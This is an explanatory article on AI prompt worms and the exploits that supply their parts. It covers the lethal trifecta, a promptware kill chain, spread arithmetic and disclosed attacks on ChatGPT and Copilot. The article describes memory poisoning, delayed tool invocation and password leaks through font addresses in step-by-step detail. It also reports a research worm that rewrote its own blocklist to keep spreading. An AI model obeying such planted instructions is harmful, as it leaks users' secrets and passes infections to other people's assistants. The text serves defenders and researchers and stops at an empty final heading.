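# AI worms and deployed assistants: the exploits that supply the parts, and whether a worm has been seen

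## What an AI worm is and what parts it needs

The kind of AI worm that matters to people who use AI assistants is a piece of text with instructions in it, one of which tells the assistant reading it to put a copy where another assistant will read and obey it. A more exact name is prompt worm, since a prompt is any text that a language model takes as input. Security researchers have made commercial assistants do most of the things a prompt worm needs, usually one at a time. Whether anyone has seen all of them together in the wild, meaning against victims who had not agreed to a test, depends a good deal on how one defines a worm.

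### How an assistant works

An assistant is a product, built on a language model, that reads a user's data and can act through tools. The model takes in text and produces more text. For each reply, the surrounding software assembles a block of text called the context window, and the model can take into account only what fits in it. The model retains nothing from the previous reply. A conversation seems continuous because the software puts the earlier part back into the window each time.

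Suppose a user asks an assistant what came in the mail this morning. The software puts the maker's standing instructions into the model's context window, followed by the user's question and the emails. If the question touches on older material, the software first searches the user's stored messages and files and adds the passages that match best, a step called retrieval. An email the user never opened can therefore reach the model if it resembles the question. Many products also have a memory, which consists of short notes about the user that the software keeps outside the model and inserts into later conversations.

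Tools work through the same window. The maker gives the model a list of functions it may request, such as searching the web, sending a message, editing a file or running a command. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the window. The model then reads the result and writes its next step. An assistant that repeats this loop many times on its own is called an agent.

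By the time the model produces its answer, the context window holds text from the maker, the user and quite possibly strangers, all in one sequence. Makers mark where each part begins and train their models to give more weight to the maker's and the user's instructions than to the contents of an email. But the marks are themselves part of the input, and the learned weighting can fail. If a stranger's email contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though it came from the user, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Security researchers call the attack zero-click when the victim does nothing beyond ordinary use of the assistant.

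Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, for example in the name field. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 8 December 2025 that the comparison puts systems at risk and that prompt injection may be the worse problem, as Computer Weekly reported in *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. The NCSC's post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, describes a system built on a language model as "inherently confusable". It says that if such a system can use tools, its designers should assume that an attacker could do as much harm as someone with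 direct access to those tools. The NCSC therefore trusts fixed limits on what the system can do more than attempts to keep hostile text out.

A conventional worm depends on a specific mistake in somebody's code, and fixing that mistake stops it. The maker of an assistant can block the route that one prompt worm uses, but the assistant can still mistake text it reads for instructions. Assistants do ignore many of the instructions they come across, and an attacker may have to try several wordings before one works.

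### Worms and viruses

The terms "worm" and "virus" are older than language models. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), an official memo on the first worm to make headlines, defined a worm as a program that can run independently, uses its host's resources and can pass a complete working version of itself to other machines. It defined a virus as code that inserts itself into a host and does nothing until the host program runs. In practice, a virus, unlike a worm, usually needs a person to open or start the infected file.

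Reynolds had in mind the program that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released on 2 November 1988. It attacked two makes of Unix computer and got in through a debugging feature of the mail program sendmail, a programming error in a network service called finger, and weak passwords or logins that required no password. A small starter program then fetched the main body, and the new copy searched for more machines. No one had to open anything for it to spread. Morris worried that administrators would fake a report of infection to keep the program out, so he had it copy itself 14% of the time even when a computer reported that it was already infected. As a result, it infected the same computers repeatedly until they were too slow to use. The number of computers it reached is still uncertain. The usual figure is 6,000, but Clifford Stoll, a system administrator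 who helped fight the worm, thought it was a couple of thousand.

By these definitions, many "AI worms" are closer to viruses. Their text cannot run by itself, so an assistant has to read it, and the assistant takes the place of the host program. The text also needs a carrier to hold it, such as an email, a document or a memory entry. Often a person has to act too. An infected email may sit in a mailbox for weeks without spreading, until the owner asks a question that happens to bring it into the context window. The term "worm" fits better when an assistant processes incoming messages automatically, because nobody has to act between one copy arriving and the next being sent.

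The label has stuck anyway, partly because of Morris II, a laboratory prompt worm for email assistants whose name recalls the 1988 program. The difference still matters in practice because it affects how fast an infection spreads. Stoll counted two thousand infected computers within fifteen hours in 1988. A prompt worm that spreads only when people question their assistants is limited by how often they do so.

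### Other things that go by the same name

Some malware spreads by conventional means but also involves AI tools. A malicious software package might copy itself between developers' accounts using stolen passwords, and run any AI coding tool it finds to search the disk for more. Or it might attack the AI tool as it would any other program. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, had an ordinary software flaw (CVE-2026-25253 in the public register of vulnerabilities) that let attackers steal credentials. In all of these cases, program code does the spreading, so the malware could still spread without the language model, which is only a convenience.

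Another kind is malware driven by a model that either travels with it or responds to it from another machine. Two 2026 studies of this kind of malware account for much of the recent discussion of AI worms.

The first came in June from the University of Toronto and partner institutions. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released a prototype into an isolated virtual network of 33 hosts. A freely downloadable model, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, worked out a separate attack for each machine. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm reached an average of 20.4 hosts. Of 954 attempts, 785 identified the right weakness, 346 of those gained administrator control, and 306 ended with a new copy running. The conditions favored the worm, since the team had planted at least one exploitable flaw on every host, every host could reach every other, and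 no defensive software was present. The main runs also drew on a shared pool of processors. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, followed on 12 October with a report on models that might replicate without access to a datacenter. In a test described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, GLM-5.2, a very large model running on a separate server, accessed emulated Android devices through a control port that required no password. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. It installed a far smaller model on each device instead of itself, because the devices could not hold anything larger. None of the smaller open models in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Anthropic expects that small models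 could do so unaided by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. That is an extrapolation, and the experiments did not include real-world security controls.

CBS News covered the Anthropic report under the headline *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. The description is fair, but readers could confuse these worms with prompt worms, which face nearly opposite obstacles. Outside experts told Live Science, for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that moving hundreds of gigabytes of model around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. A prompt worm may be a few paragraphs long, and its target already runs the model it needs, but it can do only what the assistant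 that reads it has permission to do. The Toronto prototype, by contrast, could write a new attack when the last one failed, and it even rewrote a list of blocked addresses in its own source code, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*.

One case falls between the two. The essay *Personality self-replicators* points out that a small set of text files defines an agent of the OpenClaw type, so such an agent could replicate by copying those files without moving a model, though it would depend more heavily on outside resources. Like a prompt worm, it would spread as text. But the agent would be setting up another instance of itself, perhaps on a machine it had rented or broken into, and no one else's assistant would have to mistake a stranger's words for its user's. If the files spread because other people's agents read and adopted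 them, the case would become a prompt worm.

### The six parts

For a prompt worm to pass from one victim to the next, six things have to happen.

1. Entry: the attacker's text gets into something the victim's assistant will read, such as an email, a calendar invitation, a shared file or a web page.
2. Obedience: the model acts on the text as if it were an instruction from the user. The attempt ends here if a filter removes the text first or the model treats it as mere content.
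3. Persistence: the text stays somewhere the assistant will read again. A mailbox or a folder may be enough. An attacker can also make the assistant save the instructions in its memory, which researchers call memory poisoning.
4. Action: the assistant uses a tool, or writes something, on the attacker's behalf.
5. Copying: what the assistant writes includes the instructions themselves, complete enough to work a second time.
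6. Onward transport: the copy reaches a place where another person's assistant will read it.

Onward transport from one victim is entry to the next, and a hop is the passage from the first assistant's output to the second assistant's input. Worms differ in how much they need each part. Persistence hardly matters if an assistant answers an infected email the moment it arrives, but the worm depends entirely on it if the assistant reads its mailbox only when someone asks.

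An AI worm has to get each assistant to copy its instructions closely enough that they still work. The Morris worm sent its own files, which arrived unchanged. A language model has to write the instructions out again, and models tend to rephrase an email when they summarise or reply to it. Each assistant works from the previous one's copy, so a worm that is copied successfully once may stop working by the third copy.

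Self-replication is the part most often missing from published exploits. An assistant that emails a victim's passwords to an attacker has obeyed, acted and transported something, but it sent the victim's data rather than a copy of the attacker's instructions. An assistant with a poisoned memory may follow the attacker's wishes for months and affect only its own user. Both exploits are serious and supply a working component of a worm. Neither amounts to a complete worm with replication left out for safety, because replication might not have worked.

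*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) uses a different scheme for prompts that behave like malware, which it calls "promptware". It divides an attack into seven ordered steps, known in security as a kill chain: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on objective. Most of the six parts have a counterpart among these steps. Entry and obedience fall roughly under initial access and privilege escalation, which here means overcoming the model's safety training. A worm could spread without reconnaissance (finding out what the assistant can reach) or command and control (a channel through which the compromised assistant keeps fetching new orders), but both would make it more useful to its owner.

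The important difference is in lateral movement, a single step that covers movement between systems and between users. Instructions that pass from a person's email to the same person's calendar have moved laterally without infecting anyone new. The kill chain is presented as an aid to thinking, with boundaries between stages that are not always sharp, and one step is enough for describing attacks on AI applications in general. Judging whether something is a worm requires knowing whether the instructions were copied and whose assistant read the copy.

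### Three tests for a claimed sighting

Security companies, newspapers and social media users report on AI worms, and they use the word in all the senses above. Readers can sort these reports with three tests.

The instructions must have travelled as text that an assistant obeyed. This excludes the Toronto prototype and the Anthropic experiments, in which programs and model files travelled instead. It also excludes a malicious package that spreads through stolen passwords and uses an AI tool along the way.

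An attack is a worm only if the assistant itself makes the copies. If an attacker emails the same malicious instructions to ten thousand people and a thousand of their assistants follow them, the attack is large but isn't a worm, because the attacker sent every copy and the attack ends when the attacker stops sending. A prompt that people repost by hand because they find it amusing isn't a worm either, since people make the copies.

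Finally, the copy must have taken effect on a second, independent victim without the attacker sending it again. It is not enough for the copy to arrive, because the second assistant may ignore it or a filter may catch it. The victim must be independent because researchers commonly demonstrate an attack between two accounts they control. Such a demonstration can prove that the mechanism works in a given product, with given settings, on a given day, but not that a stranger's assistant would have had the same permissions or read the message at all.

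The third test is the hardest to meet in practice, even for a genuine worm. An investigator can check the first from the text of a malicious email and the second from a record of what the assistant wrote. The third requires records from two victims, who may work for different organisations and use different products. The investigator also has to show that the second victim's infection came from the first victim and not from the attacker's original mailing.

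## Theory: the lethal trifecta, and what spreading requires beyond it

The best-known rule about attacks on AI assistants deals with a single victim. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, wrote that an attacker can steal a user's data if the user's assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could control and the model might read.

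Each of the three capabilities is useful by itself, and many assistants have them all. Access to a mailbox provides the first two, because the mailbox holds private messages and anyone can write to it. For the third, an assistant can leak data by sending an email, loading an image from a web address that contains the data, or showing a link that the user clicks. Users can also assemble the trifecta themselves by combining tools from unrelated developers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to assistants. In one exploit from 2025, a single GitHub tool had all three capabilities. It could read public issue reports that an attacker might have filed, read private code, and publish proposed changes that exposed that code.

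Makers of commercial assistants promptly fixed almost all the data-theft flaws that Willison lists, usually by blocking the channel that sent the data out. Security researcher Johann Rehberger explains why in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (Embrace The Red, 2026), a write-up of his talk on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot reads the user's mail, chats and documents by default, and some of those come from strangers, so it already has two of the three capabilities. Microsoft can realistically control only the third, the ability to send data out.

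### Removing one capability at a time

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline that lets an unsupervised agent have at most two of three capabilities similar to those in the trifecta. Its example is Email-Bot, an imaginary mail assistant that summarises new messages, searches old ones and sends replies. An attacker sends the user a spam email with instructions for Email-Bot to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The theft can succeed because Email-Bot has the whole trifecta.

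Suppose Email-Bot may read messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends. The attacker's email then never reaches the context window, so the attacker can't give Email-Bot instructions. Email-Bot still has the private messages and the sending tool, but the attacker can't use them. However, Email-Bot also can't help the user with mail from strangers.

If the designer removes private data instead, for instance by running Email-Bot in a test environment without a real mailbox, the attacker can still give Email-Bot orders and it can still send mail, but it has nothing worth stealing.

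The designer can also restrict sending, so that Email-Bot writes only to trusted recipients or waits for a person to approve each draft. Email-Bot may then still obey the attacker and gather every password in the mailbox, but it cannot send them to the attacker. In a comment on an article about the trifecta, Willison says sending is generally the easiest capability to remove.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for the same theft to succeed. The agent must have access to a secret, something must activate the malicious instruction, the agent must have authority to act, a route out must be open, and an adversary must be able to receive and decode the secret. By this account, an attacker whose server is offline steals nothing, even from an assistant with the full trifecta.

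### What a worm needs from the same assistant

Now suppose the spam email tells Email-Bot to copy the instructions into every message it sends. The three restrictions work differently against this attack.

Removing an assistant's access to private data does little to stop a worm from spreading. Email-Bot can copy a paragraph into a reply to whoever emailed it without knowing anything confidential. A worm can spread without old messages or an address book, though these would help it find recipients and write something plausible around the copied text.

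The trusted-sender rule keeps out the attacker's first email but may not keep out the second copy. If a colleague's assistant has no such rule and becomes infected, the next copy arrives from the colleague's account, and Email-Bot accepts it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* notes that a compromised mail assistant can similarly send phishing emails from the victim's account in the victim's style, and recipients cannot tell the difference. A trusted-recipient rule has the same weakness, because it stops Email-Bot from writing to the attacker but still lets it write to the user's usual contacts, the people a worm would spread to. Human approval of each draft works against both attacks if the person notices the extra text. However, an attacker can ask for that text in a color that matches the background, and Meta lists users who blindly click through warnings among the ways its designs can fail.

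Theft requires a way to send data to the attacker, while spreading requires a way to reach other assistants. In one of Rehberger's attacks on Copilot, the victim opens a shared Word document and types a greeting to Copilot. Hidden instructions in the document make Copilot find a particular email and build a small web page, with the email's contents written into the address of a font. When the browser tries to load the font, it sends that address to the attacker's server. The attacker gets the email, but no assistant reads the server's log, so nobody else becomes infected. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw, CVE-2026-24299, in March 2026. An assistant that can only comment on documents inside a company cannot contact an outside attacker, but its comments could infect any colleague whose assistant reads them.

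A thief also avoids the worm's copying problem, because a stolen password has to get through only once. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a simulation of personal assistants whose users exchange files, found that assistants summarised or paraphrased the instructions or left parts out, so the attack got weaker with each hop. In the main experiments, infected assistants therefore passed every new document through the attacker's server, which put a clean copy of the instructions back in. This repair makes the worm more reliable, but also dependent on an outward channel again. If a company blocks unknown servers, the repair fails and the worm can spread only through the copies that assistants make by themselves.

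### Whether the trifecta is too coarse

An assistant with only two of the three capabilities can still do damage. For example, an attacker who wants to delete someone's files does not need to send any data out. Willison largely agrees, writing in a November 2025 post in his series *Prompt injection* that the trifecta covers only data theft, and that agents with tools face other and sometimes nastier risks.

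Meta's guideline deals with this by treating the power to change things and the power to communicate as one capability. Its diagram originally labelled each pair of capabilities "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the private-data category also includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without that access can change only systems that don't matter, such as an isolated sandbox. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk".

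A worm is a good test of Ayzenberg's reply, which works only if other people's assistants count among the systems that matter. An assistant that turns public enquiries into drafts, with no access to anything confidential, can still put other systems at risk. If it saves the drafts in a shared folder that the finance department's assistant reads, an instruction in a public enquiry can reach an assistant that makes payments. Matsuoka describes a similar arrangement in a hypothetical company, where agents that can only draft text pass on the instructions and agents with access to cloud systems execute them.

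The objection shows that the trifecta is a bad test for worms, but not that it is a bad test for theft. The drafting assistant passes the test even though it can spread an infection, and an assistant that can send data out only through web requests fails even though it can't spread one.

### The promptware kill chain

*The Promptware Kill Chain*, by Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman, Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi, treats data theft as only one of several ways an attack can end. Its seven stages match the six parts of a worm as follows.

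1. **Initial access** begins when the attacker plants the prompt and ends when it is in the model's context window. The prompt may be text, an image or a sound recording. This is entry.
2. **Privilege escalation**, or jailbreaking, forms part of obedience. An attacker can skip it by asking only for things the model would do anyway, and a mail assistant sends mail all day.
3. **Reconnaissance** comes after the break-in, whereas a conventional hacker does it before. The prompt makes the model look for files, tools and places to store instructions. None of the six parts corresponds to it, and an attacker who already knows the product can leave it out.
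4. **Persistence** has the same name in both schemes, and the kill chain distinguishes two forms. Instructions in an email or a calendar entry wait until a search retrieves them, which may never happen. Instructions in the assistant's long-term memory go into every later conversation.
5. **Command and control** is a remote instruction channel. It requires persistence and an assistant that fetches material from the internet. Without one, a worm's owner cannot change its orders after release.
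6. **Lateral movement** corresponds to copying and onward transport if the instructions reach another user, and otherwise to action.
7. **Actions on objective** are what the attacker ultimately wants, such as stolen data, a fraudulent payment, an opened window in a smart home or a program running on the victim's computer. The stage corresponds to action. Brodt and colleagues place the lethal trifecta here, as the set of preconditions for data theft.

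The paper sorts 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 by these stages. None of the three attacks from 2023 went beyond three stages. The number of attacks with four or more stages is at least 21 in the abstract but 15 in the introduction; the paper's table supports the higher number.

Attacks have become more elaborate, but the number of stages does not reliably show how close an attack is to being a worm. Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot, has five stages, including a remote instruction channel, but does not spread beyond its victim. The laboratory worm Morris II also has five stages. Of the table's 36 entries, 11 involve lateral movement, and in four of those the attack abused permissions the application already had. The table marks four entries as self-replicating: Morris II, an attack on ChatGPT called ZombieAgent, a worm that spreads through code repositories,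 and a worm that spreads between the agents of a single system.

### A simple model of spread

An attack may include all six parts and still fade away after one or two hops. Epidemiologists describe the difference with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. For a prompt worm that travels in messages or files, a simple version is

R = items sent onward × share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant × chance that the item enters the assistant's context × chance that the assistant follows the item's instructions and copies it.

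The first factor is the total number of items one infected assistant sends before someone cleans it up. For simplicity, we assume each item goes to a different person. The values below are all assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Factor | Mixed recipients | Inside one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Items sent onward | 40 | 40 |
| Share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant | 0.10 | 0.80 |
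| Chance that the item enters the context | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the assistant obeys and copies | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| R | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Among mixed recipients, one infection causes 0.2 more on average, those cause another 0.04, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25 cases for each one that the attacker starts. An attacker who infects a thousand people directly would get about 250 further victims. Most infections would still come directly from the attacker's mass mailing, and the spread would end soon after the attacker stopped.

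The firm differs only in that 80% of its staff use the same vulnerable assistant. This makes R 1.6, so each round of infections is larger than the last. With no limit on the number of people to infect, the tenth round alone would add about 110 new cases. R exceeds 1 when more than 50% of recipients are vulnerable, so the same text could die out on the open internet but spread widely through an organisation that has bought one product for everybody.

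Chance also affects whether a worm spreads, especially at the start. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) models the spread from one compromised agent as a branching process, in which each infected agent has a fixed number of independent chances to infect another. With 40 chances of 4% each, as in the firm, about a fifth of first infections reach nobody, and about 35% of outbreaks die out on their own even though R is 1.6. A single failed release would therefore be weak evidence that a worm can't spread.

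According to the same study, R depends only on the product of its factors. If a better model obeys the worm a tenth as often but the assistant now posts to a list with ten times as many readers, R stays the same. A worm spreads particularly easily on a forum where every agent reads every post.

A worm's spread depends on how likely its prompt is to enter an agent's context, which is easy to overlook. *Prompt Infection* (2024) released a self-copying prompt into a simulated society of agents that retrieved memories partly by importance score. The number of infected agents soon fell to zero. The infection did better when the prompt also manipulated the model that assigned the scores, so that agents retrieved it more often.

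Partial defences can be more useful against a worm than against a thief. Willison dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. He is right about a determined thief, who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. But in the firm, a defence that halves an assistant's chance of obeying the worm cuts R from 1.6 to 0.8, so the outbreak fades. This assumes the defence fails at random. If the attacker finds wording that always gets past it, every exact copy of the worm will too.

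### What the model leaves out

The formula treats its factors as constant, but a patch can change them abruptly and could push R below 1 partway through an outbreak. The maker of a hosted assistant may be able to block a route for all its users at once. Willison observes that OpenAI can watch its entire user base for new kinds of attack, which should leave a successful attack only a short time to work.

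When infected agents are cleaned up slowly, one at a time, R depends on the period it covers, so published values are comparable only if they cover the same period. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects the spread of a laboratory worm among agents that each have five contacts. For the most resistant model, it multiplies five contacts by a success rate of 0.40 and gets 2.0 new infections per infected agent in one cycle of interaction. But it also assumes that only 5% of infected agents recover per cycle, which makes R about 21 over the whole life of an infection. Because some agents are always recovering, the projected share infected levels off at about 95%.

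Repeat contacts can speed up or slow an outbreak. In the worked example, a message to someone with a vulnerable assistant has a 5% chance of infecting it (0.25 × 0.20). If three infected colleagues write to the same person, the chance rises to about 14%. But as an outbreak grows, more messages go to people whose assistants are already infected. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each early infection caused 1.3 to 2.1 others, and this number (R) fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. One document was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after the first, so clearing an assistant's memory would not have protected it if it read the document again.

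The 20% chance of obedience could mean that every vulnerable assistant obeys one time in five, in which case sending each one more copies helps the worm. It could also mean that one assistant in five has a setting that makes it always obey while the others never do, and then extra copies achieve nothing. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster in this second way. It treats R as something to estimate for each deployment, because R can't be determined by testing a single step.

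Paraphrasing weakens a worm even when all other conditions favor its spread. Suppose that each round of copying in the firm makes the text 20% less likely to work. R starts at 1.6 and falls to 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82. The outbreak grows for three rounds, then shrinks and ends after ten or eleven cases on average. Without paraphrasing, it could have reached most of the company. For a worm that depends on a model to copy its text, paraphrasing may be the most important omission.

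Finally, one average can hide large differences between victims. In the same simulations, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. Two groups can also sustain an infection together that would die out in either one alone. In an example Matsuoka gives with invented numbers, each infected agent in a well-connected group infects 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated one. Each infected agent in the isolated group infects 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the connected one. The rates within each group are below 1, but infections pass back and forth between the groups, and the combined reproduction number is 1.092. Isolating messages, quarantining imported files and removing infections sooner reduce it to 0.381 in the example. A firm and its suppliers could sustain an infection in the same way, and neither would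 find the danger by measuring only the infections among its own staff.

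## Disclosed exploits: instructions that stay in an assistant's memory

An attacker's instructions in an email or web page usually affect only the conversation where the assistant reads them, unless a later search retrieves them. If the attacker gets them into the assistant's memory, the software will load them into later conversations. Since 2024, researchers have done this with ChatGPT, Gemini, the coding agent Claude Code and several versions of Microsoft Copilot.

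### How memory works, and why one write is enough

Saving a memory is an ordinary tool call. If a user mentions that she is vegetarian, the model can save a short note saying so. When she asks for a restaurant weeks later, the model receives the note along with her question and does not need the original conversation.

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Microsoft's assistant, the tool is called record_memory. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot keeps saved memories, custom instructions, and details it infers from past chats in a hidden folder of the user's Exchange mailbox. The feature is on by default. A saved memory stays until the user deletes it, even if they delete the chat that produced it. An administrator can switch the feature off for everyone, but this stops Copilot from using saved memories without erasing them. A malicious entry could start working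 again if the administrator switched the feature back on.

A prompt injection that reaches the memory tool has to succeed only once. The note it saves will remain even if the user deletes the malicious document and closes the chat. Microsoft similarly wrote in a June 2026 post on memory security that an attacker has to achieve everything in a single prompt if the assistant has no memory, whereas a planted memory can act long after the original context is gone, when the user is less alert and investigators have less evidence.

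The model may not follow the note every time. But the note now comes from a store meant for the user's own wishes, so the model has less reason to distrust it than it had to distrust the document. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, calls this mixing of untrusted and trusted data "trust laundering".

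### SpAIware: ChatGPT on the Mac

OpenAI introduced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users in early September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). Johann Rehberger, whose later work on Copilot produced the font attack, found that he could plant false memories in ChatGPT. TechSpot reports that OpenAI called this a safety issue rather than a security issue and closed his report.

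A month later, Rehberger submitted a new report with a more alarming demonstration, an attack he named SpAIware. The victim asked ChatGPT to open a link to a malicious image. The ChatGPT app for macOS then sent Rehberger's server a word-for-word copy of everything the victim typed and ChatGPT answered, according to Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024). The leak continued in new chats because the malicious instructions were stored in ChatGPT's memory.

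OpenAI already had a defence against leaks through links and images. Since the end of 2023, an app could check with an OpenAI service whether an address was safe before displaying it, according to Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on Embrace The Red. The attack on the macOS app still worked. OpenAI released a corrected version by the end of September 2024, although TechSpot called the fix partial.

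SpAIware combined two weaknesses that a maker can fix separately. One let untrusted content write to the assistant's memory, and the other let the assistant send data out. Blocking the outgoing data stops the spying, but an attacker who can still write to memory can make the assistant mislead its user indefinitely.

### Delayed tool invocation

Developers can make it harder for a document to trigger the memory tool. For example, if the user has asked only for a summary, the software can block the memory tool while the model is reading the document. Delayed tool invocation can get around such rules. The planted instructions tell the model to wait and use the tool after the user's next message, if that message meets some easy condition. By then the most recent input comes from the user, so the tool call looks like a response to the user rather than to the document.

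Attackers often make the assistant repeat the condition in its answer, because this makes the instructions more likely to work later. Rehberger says on Embrace The Red that the delay sometimes gets past a real security control but more often gets past guardrails, the softer training and filtering that make a model refuse. He described the technique in 2024 and used it against the long-term memory of Google's Gemini in 2025.

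The technique requires the user to answer a question from the assistant, but nothing about the question suggests that an answer will save anything to memory. Once the user has given the assistant the document, the attack is zero-click by the usual definition, because replying to an assistant is ordinary use.

### CVE-2026-24299: a biography that leaks passwords

Microsoft 365 Copilot got a memory tool in 2025. Rehberger soon found that a document could make it save standing instructions and false facts about the user. After one demonstration, Copilot answered English questions in Mandarin. A document could also make Copilot delete memories, so an attacker could erase the user's real preferences or evidence of the attack. The only sign of a change was a memory-update notice in small type under the user's message.

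The most serious version joined the memory flaw to a leak. As Rehberger describes it on Embrace The Red, the attack went as follows.

1. The attacker prepares a document that looks like a biography of Albert Einstein, with instructions for Copilot in the middle.
2. The user uploads it and asks for a summary.
3. Copilot gives a normal summary and ends by asking whether the information was helpful.
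4. The user replies "yes" or "no". Either answer triggers the memory tool, and Copilot saves an instruction about how to handle passwords and codes.
5. In a later, unrelated conversation, the user pastes in a password. Copilot follows the saved instruction and leaks the password through the address of a font, as in Rehberger's Word attack.

Rehberger needed several attempts to find this way of sending data out. Copilot could display web pages inside the chat, but it removed ordinary images from them. A background image in the page's style sheet got through. Browsers still blocked some of these images, because each website that hosts Copilot gives the browser a list of servers from which it may load content. The lists differed between Word, Excel and the chat site, and they were looser for fonts than for images, so a font worked in more places. But Copilot showed the page's code by default,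 and the browser would not load the font until someone switched to the preview. Rehberger added a request for Copilot to show the preview, and it did.

The attack stored in memory stole less at a time than the version in which a Word document makes Copilot look up an existing email, because it had to wait for the user to paste secrets into Copilot. But it needed no further contact with the malicious document, and it affected every later conversation until someone deleted the memory.

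Rehberger first reported the leak on 16 October 2025 and sent Microsoft the complete attack on 19 November. Microsoft reported fixing the memory flaw on 6 December and the leak on 5 March 2026. Rehberger thinks the December fix was mainly more model training and more filtering of incoming content. If so, it would have stopped new malicious memories without removing old ones. Unless Microsoft also deleted existing entries, a memory planted in November could have kept leaking passwords until the March fix.

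Rehberger found similar weaknesses in the consumer version of Copilot, which has separate tools for saving, searching and deleting "durable facts". An uploaded file could add to these facts until Microsoft fixed the flaw, also on 6 December. In a separate attack on the Copilot built into the Edge browser, he made it read out the user's memories and open a web address containing them. He is not sure the two weaknesses ever existed at the same time, so he did not show that the consumer version could be made to leak continuously, as the workplace version could.

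### Web pages that write to memory

Rehberger's Copilot attacks started from a file that the user uploaded or opened. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed in June 2026 that a web page was enough. When someone used "Summarise with Copilot" on a malicious page, the page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. The memory then stayed active across the user's web and work sessions until the user deleted it. Text from a public page could thus influence Copilot while it handled the user's work, even though the page was no longer in the context window.

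Microsoft deployed a fix to every customer organisation, and customers did not need to do anything. Måløy indicates in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 28 July 2026) that the memory attack no longer works.

In August, the data-security company Varonis published *CoSnitch* (2026), which describes another set of three flaws in the consumer version, Copilot Personal. It presents them as one chain that starts with a single click. But the memory flaw did not need that click, and the chain is easier to understand as two attacks.

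The one-click attack began with a link to Copilot's real website. Many assistants accept links that fill in a prompt for the user, and Microsoft (2026) has found companies using such links to plant promotional memories. The user normally has to press Enter to run the prompt, but Varonis found an undocumented link setting that made Copilot run it as soon as the page loaded. The prompt could instruct Copilot to search the user's connected email, files and calendar, put what it found into a web address, and fetch that address. The prompt kept running even if the user closed the tab at once.

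The memory attack began when the user asked Copilot to summarise a web page. Copilot followed a hidden command on the page to save an instruction to memory, while returning a plausible summary. In one test, the planted memory made Copilot tell the user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. Varonis says a prompt delivered by the link could also have written to memory, but its work on the link focused on stealing data.

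These flaws also differ in how a user could avoid them. A cautious person might refuse to click a strange link to Copilot but may well ask for a summary of an unfamiliar page because she doesn't want to read it all, so she won't see the hidden text.

Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025 and says Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft applied the patch on its own servers, so users had nothing to install, and the flaw is tracked as CVE-2026-24301. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone used the attack in the wild.

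Judging by the dates, some of the fixes seem to have been narrow. Microsoft had reported on 6 December that uploaded files could no longer write to consumer Copilot's memory. If the August date applies to the memory flaw as well as the link, web pages could still do so for another eight months. In the workplace version too, Måløy's attack through a web page came after the December fix for documents. The web pages and the files were different routes to the same flaw, which was that Copilot would save to memory what a stranger's text instructed it to save.

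A planted memory lasts only until the user deletes it in the settings, although Varonis says it lasts forever. The company warns that the memory survives a password change or the re-enrolment of a device. That warning is sound, because the usual response to a stolen account is to change the password and end all sessions, and neither step removes the memory. Varonis also says that planting a memory leaves no log entry for security software to find. It tested Copilot Personal, so its findings do not contradict what Microsoft has since announced about the workplace version.

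### Microsoft's safeguards

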